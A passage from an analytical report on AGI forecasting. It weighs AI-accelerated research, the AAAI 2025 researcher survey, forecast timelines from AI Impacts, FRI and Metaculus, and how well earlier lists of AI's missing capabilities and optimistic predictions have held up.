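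Companies' own impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are less reliable than measurements. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share productivity figures and records of changes to their code with regulators or independent evaluators. They also warn that if each new advance is harder to find than the last, it may take more automation just to keep progress at its present rate.

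Even a large speed-up in research would have a limited effect on the most pessimistic estimate. If AI doubled the pace of research, the next ten years would contain 20 years' worth of trials, and the calendar-year estimate would rise from 2.6 to 5.1 percent. A tenfold speed-up would raise it to 21 percent. Under Lindy's law, doubling the pace would cut the median wait for an idea as big as the transformer from nine years to four and a half.

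A tenfold speed-up would probably require the accelerating feedback loop described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this feedback is not yet self-sustaining. AI can therefore help researchers get through the list of known methods sooner, but there is no sign so far that the process would continue without the researchers.

### Whether present systems could invent their successors

Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the view that scaling won't be enough. On this view, present architectures may be unable either to reach AGI or to invent the architecture that would. Finding that architecture would take a creative leap that today's systems can't reliably make, so people would have to find it first. If this is right, automating research would speed up the tuning of models but barely shorten the wait for the missing idea.

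The best evidence for this objection is that AI research agents seem to lack judgement more than skill, as in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. Architectures are also hard to judge from small experiments. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so an AI that tested thousands of designs on tiny models could easily discard one as important as the transformer.

But the history of the transformer also counts against the objection. Its inventors didn't need a wholly new concept, because attention had existed for three years. They saw that a network could work without the other components used alongside it. AI systems can combine and remove known parts, and OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts suggest that they can also find original arguments when a computer can check the result. They don't have to invent reliably. One working architecture in a thousand proposals is enough if developers have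 enough compute to find out which one works. Testing architectures requires large training runs, so compute limits the search even when the system is original enough to propose a good one.

People and AI can also divide the work. If people supply the ideas and AI does the engineering, researchers can test more ideas and may find the missing one sooner. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of a self-sustaining loop than against forecasts of faster progress.

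Researchers could test the claim that language models can't make an architectural leap as large as the transformer by training one only on text from before 2017, giving it enough compute for experiments, and seeing whether it arrives at something similar. Success would refute the claim, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the model would have less text to learn from than today's models and because the leap to AGI might be larger or smaller than the leap to the transformer.

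## Weighing expert opinion and the record of earlier versions of the claim

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, most people who have to judge the thesis will rely on what AI researchers believe. Sceptics most often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the researchers who answered its question about AGI, 76 percent thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

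### Who answered AAAI, and what they were asked

AAAI (2025) published the survey in March 2025 as part of *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which covers 17 topics. Its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report with her. Of the 475 people who answered the survey, about 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. One in five was a student. AAAI had over 4,000 members in 2019, according to CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, so most members probably didn't take part.

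News reports usually applied the 76 percent to all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI, which includes robotics. If a third had answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent would represent about 120 people. Even then, random sampling error would be only about 7 points either way, so a clear majority would remain. Self-selection is a bigger worry, and AAAI warns about it in the chapter on embodied AI.

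It's also unclear what respondents took "current approaches" to cover. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, kept the general phrase. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as scaling up large language models, and TechSpot described it as adding computing power and data to current models. These claims differ, because someone who expects a language model to reach AGI once it has a better memory could call scaling in TechSpot's sense "unlikely" to succeed and still think the current approach is basically right. Models trained to reason at length were also only a few months old, and some respondents may have counted them as a new approach while others didn't.

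The survey is good evidence that many academics rejected the idea that AGI needs only scale. It is much weaker evidence for the concept claim, because respondents could think that scaling is insufficient and still think they knew what to add, as many evidently did. Of those asked about reasoning, 61.8 percent said that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be *symbolic*, meaning that the system works with explicit facts and rules. Nobody can measure what percentage of a system is symbolic, so the number is only a rough sign of what respondents favoured. But symbolic AI dates from the 1950s, and joining it to neural networks would combine known methods, so it counts as known but unproven.

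The gaps the panel named are familiar too. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists them as long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Researchers have candidate methods for all of these. The chapter on reasoning leaves open whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic AI. The chapter on embodied AI suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a machine that performs at human level across many tasks.

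People can name a gap without knowing how to fill it, and some respondents may have thought that no existing method would work. The survey also supports the concept claim a little, since the claim would be false if scaling were enough. But nobody asked respondents whether the missing idea was unknown, so the 76 percent figure doesn't measure how many believe that it is.

A smaller poll, in which researchers at a 2024 workshop on AGI estimated how far away it was, has the same limitation. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) suggests that those who answered "more than two decades" might doubt the current approach or think that fundamental understanding is missing. That is a guess, and someone might also give a late date because they expect money for data centres to run out.

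### How the expected dates have moved

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys, which ask researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in 2023. In a later AI Impacts survey, the median was 2042.

Before 2022, the forecast date for human-level AI had hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of people who had also taken part in 2016. The median forecast in 2016 was 2058, and the 2019 result wasn't significantly different. Yet the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. They may have thought that general intelligence depends on something other than language ability, or they may not have considered what the progress in language implied.

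The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, moved even more, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters are using the available evidence well, they should move their dates later about as often as earlier, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters had been reacting too slowly, although it doesn't guarantee that the next revision will go the same way.

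The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. Its survey of April and May 2026 used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares its results with the others.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
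|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | 2028 |
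| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, which passes harder tests | 2032 |

The "if" in FRI's dates is easy to miss. Its experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Half of that 80 percent falls before 2050, so their answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by then. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions.)

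Definitions explain much of the spread. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus has to choose tests with a clear pass mark, which makes its target narrower and probably easier. This report's definition of AGI requires most cognitive work instead of all of it, so it should be met earlier than FRI's or AI Impacts'. But definitions can't explain why AI Impacts' two dates are so far apart, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Respondents evidently react to the wording, and Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

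The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which followed the interim report of 2024, describes a range of outcomes instead of predicting a date for AGI. It lists as plausible a slowdown or plateau by 2030, continued progress at the recent pace, and a sharp acceleration from AI that helps with AI research. That range is too wide to support or refute the thesis.

### Whose opinion a survey measures

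Who answers a survey can affect the result as much as how the questions are worded. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) and got 170 answers. The largest group was 72 people from a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The conference group had a response rate of 64 percent, compared with 31 percent overall, and typically expected human-level AI sooner. People who think AGI is near are more likely to attend a conference about it and to fill in a questionnaire about it.

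AAAI's respondents could be biased in the other direction. Academics had less access than company researchers to the newest models, and many AAAI members have spent their careers on methods other than neural networks. Company researchers have the opposite incentive, since predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing (Fortune, 2025).

Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 FRI's experts were asked how likely AI was by 2040 to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less. OpenAI has recently made claims about two subjects on that list, the Navier–Stokes equations and Yang–Mills theory. If mathematicians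 accept either claim as a solution to the prize problem, it will have come 14 years before 2040 and greatly surprised the more sceptical quarter. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Another well-known bias is the *moving horizon*, the tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks. The evidence for it comes from a limited set of predictions. The large surveys don't fit it well, because their median forecast fell from 42 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

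### RAND's three groups of forecasters

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters by their views on how AI progress works. This is more useful for judging the thesis than another median forecast would be.

*Scaling maximalists* expect AGI to arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s through more compute, small improvements in algorithms, and help from AI in research. They reject the claim that AGI needs ideas that no technology road map contains.

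*Paradigm shift advocates* think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs substantial additions. Some expect targeted improvements to be enough and predict AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others expect a more radical departure and think AGI could take until the 2050s or later. Only this more pessimistic group clearly supports the concept claim. The AAAI result places most respondents among the paradigm shift advocates but does little to show which group they belong to.

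*Economic skeptics* mainly doubt that AGI would quickly transform the economy, because companies are slow to reorganise, regulators intervene or robots remain scarce. They can still expect AGI to exist soon, so counting them as supporters of the thesis would be a mistake.

### Four lists of what was missing

Enough time has passed to check some of the sceptics' lists of what AI is missing, and four lists from 2017 to 2022 are specific enough to be worth checking.

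The first is the JASON report to the US Defense Department, from January 2017. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, summarised it at the time. JASON acknowledged the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks but saw no comparable progress toward AGI, which it associated with pursuing long-term goals. It wrote that existing autonomous weapons were not even a small step toward that kind of autonomy. It also said that developers had neglected reliability, and that nobody knew whether engineers could verify neural networks as they verify other software. (The phrase "far over the horizon", which describes sentient machines, is FAS's own.)

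The second list is a 20-year road map for AI research that AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium, a US research body, published in 2019. It has milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years. Ninety-one researchers drew it up at workshops on *integrated intelligence* (combining separate skills in one system), *meaningful interaction* with people, and *self-aware learning* (systems that know the limits of what they have learned). In its introduction to the road map, the Computing Research Association predicted that AI systems would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" after the 20 years.

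Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the third list in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He named four conceptual breakthroughs that human-level AI would need: language with common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, the discovery of useful high-level actions, and the ability to manage its own thinking.

The last is Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding, and that scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbols.

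| List | Said to be missing | Achieved since, and how | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 2017 | Pursuit of long-term goals | Agents that finish long software projects, through scale and reinforcement learning | Goals that the system chooses for itself |
| JASON, 2017 | Reliability and verification | Automatic checks of code and proofs, an old idea applied to new models | Dependable answers where no check exists |
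| Road map, 2019 | Integrated intelligence | One model that reads, sees, writes code and uses tools, mostly through scale | Lasting memory |
| Road map, 2019 | Meaningful interaction | Fluent conversation, through scale and training on people's ratings | Getting to know a colleague over months |
| Road map, 2019 | Self-aware learning | Models that more often admit ignorance, through changes in training | A dependable sense of their own errors |
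| Russell, 2019 | Language and common sense | Most everyday language, through scale | Physical common sense |
| Russell, 2019 | Cumulative learning | Original proofs, through scale and reinforcement learning | New basic concepts and lasting new skills |
| Russell, 2019 | Useful high-level actions | Plans for long software tasks, through reinforcement learning | Plans whose success takes weeks to judge |
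| Russell, 2019 | Managing one's own thinking | Models that adjust how long they reason, through a new way of training | Judging which questions are worth pursuing |
| Marcus, 2022 | Reasoning | Strong results in mathematics and code, through scale and the same new way of training | Sound judgement in open-ended research |
| Marcus, 2022 | Truthfulness | Fewer invented answers in some models, through changes in training | An end to hallucination |
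| Marcus, 2022 | Symbols combined with networks | Models that write programs and formal proofs, a combination of known methods | Agreement on whether this is what he meant |

All twelve exist at least in part today, but hardly any is complete. Language is the closest. Russell called it a conceptual breakthrough still to come, but the transformer was already two years old when his book came out, and most of the later progress came from enlarging it. This counts against the claim that new concepts are needed, because a distinguished researcher thought a new idea was necessary where an existing one turned out to be nearly enough. He could reply that fluent text isn't understanding, but under the economic definition only the quality of the work matters.

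Reasoning is harder to classify. Prompting models to reason step by step was a new idea in 2022, but the original experiments found that it helped only very large models, so neither the idea nor the scale would have been enough alone. Anyone scoring these lists can change the totals for "scale" and "new idea" by choosing how to label cases like this.

Some parts of Marcus's essay have held up better than others. A year after he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better at reasoning than its predecessors. His complaint about truthfulness is still valid more than four years later. Models that run programs and check proofs in Lean combine neural networks with symbols, so he can claim some credit for the remedy. But engineers built these systems by connecting existing symbolic tools to a language model, and they didn't need a new theory of how to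 merge the two.

It is too early to judge the road map's own prediction, which runs to 2039. By its imprecise standards, AI systems in late 2026 may already be closer to general capabilities than its organisers expected them to be in 2039.

### Predictions that AGI was close

Optimists have made more definite mistakes. In the best-known one, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, within 20 years, "of doing any work a man can do". He and his colleague Allen Newell had made ten-year predictions in 1958, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a five-year one in 2016.

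| Prediction | Deadline | Position at the deadline | Achieved since, and how | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | Programs played like amateurs | Deep Blue's victory in 1997, through search on much faster hardware | Nothing |
| Newell and Simon, 1958: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1968 | Programs proved theorems that people already knew | Proofs of open problems, most strikingly in 2026, through large neural networks | Little, if the recent proofs hold up |
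| Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 | Programs gave expert advice in a few narrow fields | Much programming and writing, through large neural networks | Most occupations as a whole, and most physical work |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will outperform radiologists | 2021 | Programs matched doctors at reading some types of scan | Wider use in hospitals, through more data and better networks | The rest of the radiologist's job |

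Simon's error supports both halves of the thesis. The fastest computer of 1965 performed about 3 million FLOP/s, some 300 million times less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, so AGI almost certainly needed computing power that no road map contained. It also needed ideas that no road map contained, since Simon relied on symbolic programs and today's systems use several methods that nobody had thought of in 1965. Both claims remained true for decades.

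Hinton made a different kind of error by treating one task as if it were the whole job, though he was roughly right about what networks would learn to see. Forecasters who rely on benchmark scores today risk making the same mistake.

More recent predictions are often too vague to be proved wrong, and Gobble's claim has the same defect. Amodei, for example, has said that a milestone of this kind "could come as early as 2026", according to Fortune. Because he said "could", the prediction won't be proved wrong if 2026 ends without the milestone.

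### How much the record can show

Counting dated predictions favours sceptics. Until AGI exists, only predictions that it would arrive by a date now past can be shown to be wrong, so the sceptics' record will be perfect until AGI arrives, whether that is two years away or two hundred. Predictions about particular abilities are more informative, because some have come true. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s expected these abilities much too early, while researchers surveyed since 2016 have repeatedly expected them too late.

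Four lists are also a small sample, and they aren't independent. Russell wrote one list, advised on the 2019 road map and sat on the 2025 panel. CRA's list of contributors includes ten of the 25 members of that panel, counting Rossi. When the same people name the same gaps six years apart, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. It is still some evidence, because they had six years to change their minds.

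The lists most weaken the argument that AGI must be far away because an idea is missing. JASON was right in January 2017 that neural networks lacked something important, and Google's researchers published the transformer five months later. Russell warns against this inference in his own book. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran nine years later. Rutherford was right that nobody knew how to do it, but he couldn't infer from that how long it would take somebody to find out.

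The record counts less against the narrower belief that *something* is missing, because something has been missing in every case so far. The transformer and the newer ways of training models to reason removed some of the items on these lists without producing AGI, and each success made other gaps easier to see. Pointing to those gaps is not always moving the goalposts, since people can learn what a job requires by watching a machine fail at it.

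Some gaps on these lists have also persisted. Reliability was on JASON's list in 2017 and, as truthfulness, on Marcus's in 2022, and it remains a problem after an enormous increase in training compute. Cumulative learning was on Russell's list in 2019, and the AAAI panel named a closely related problem, continual learning, in 2025. A gap that reappears for years while others close is better evidence of a real obstacle than the length of any one list. But developers have several methods to try on both problems, and the field has taken much longer than seven to nine years to close other gaps.
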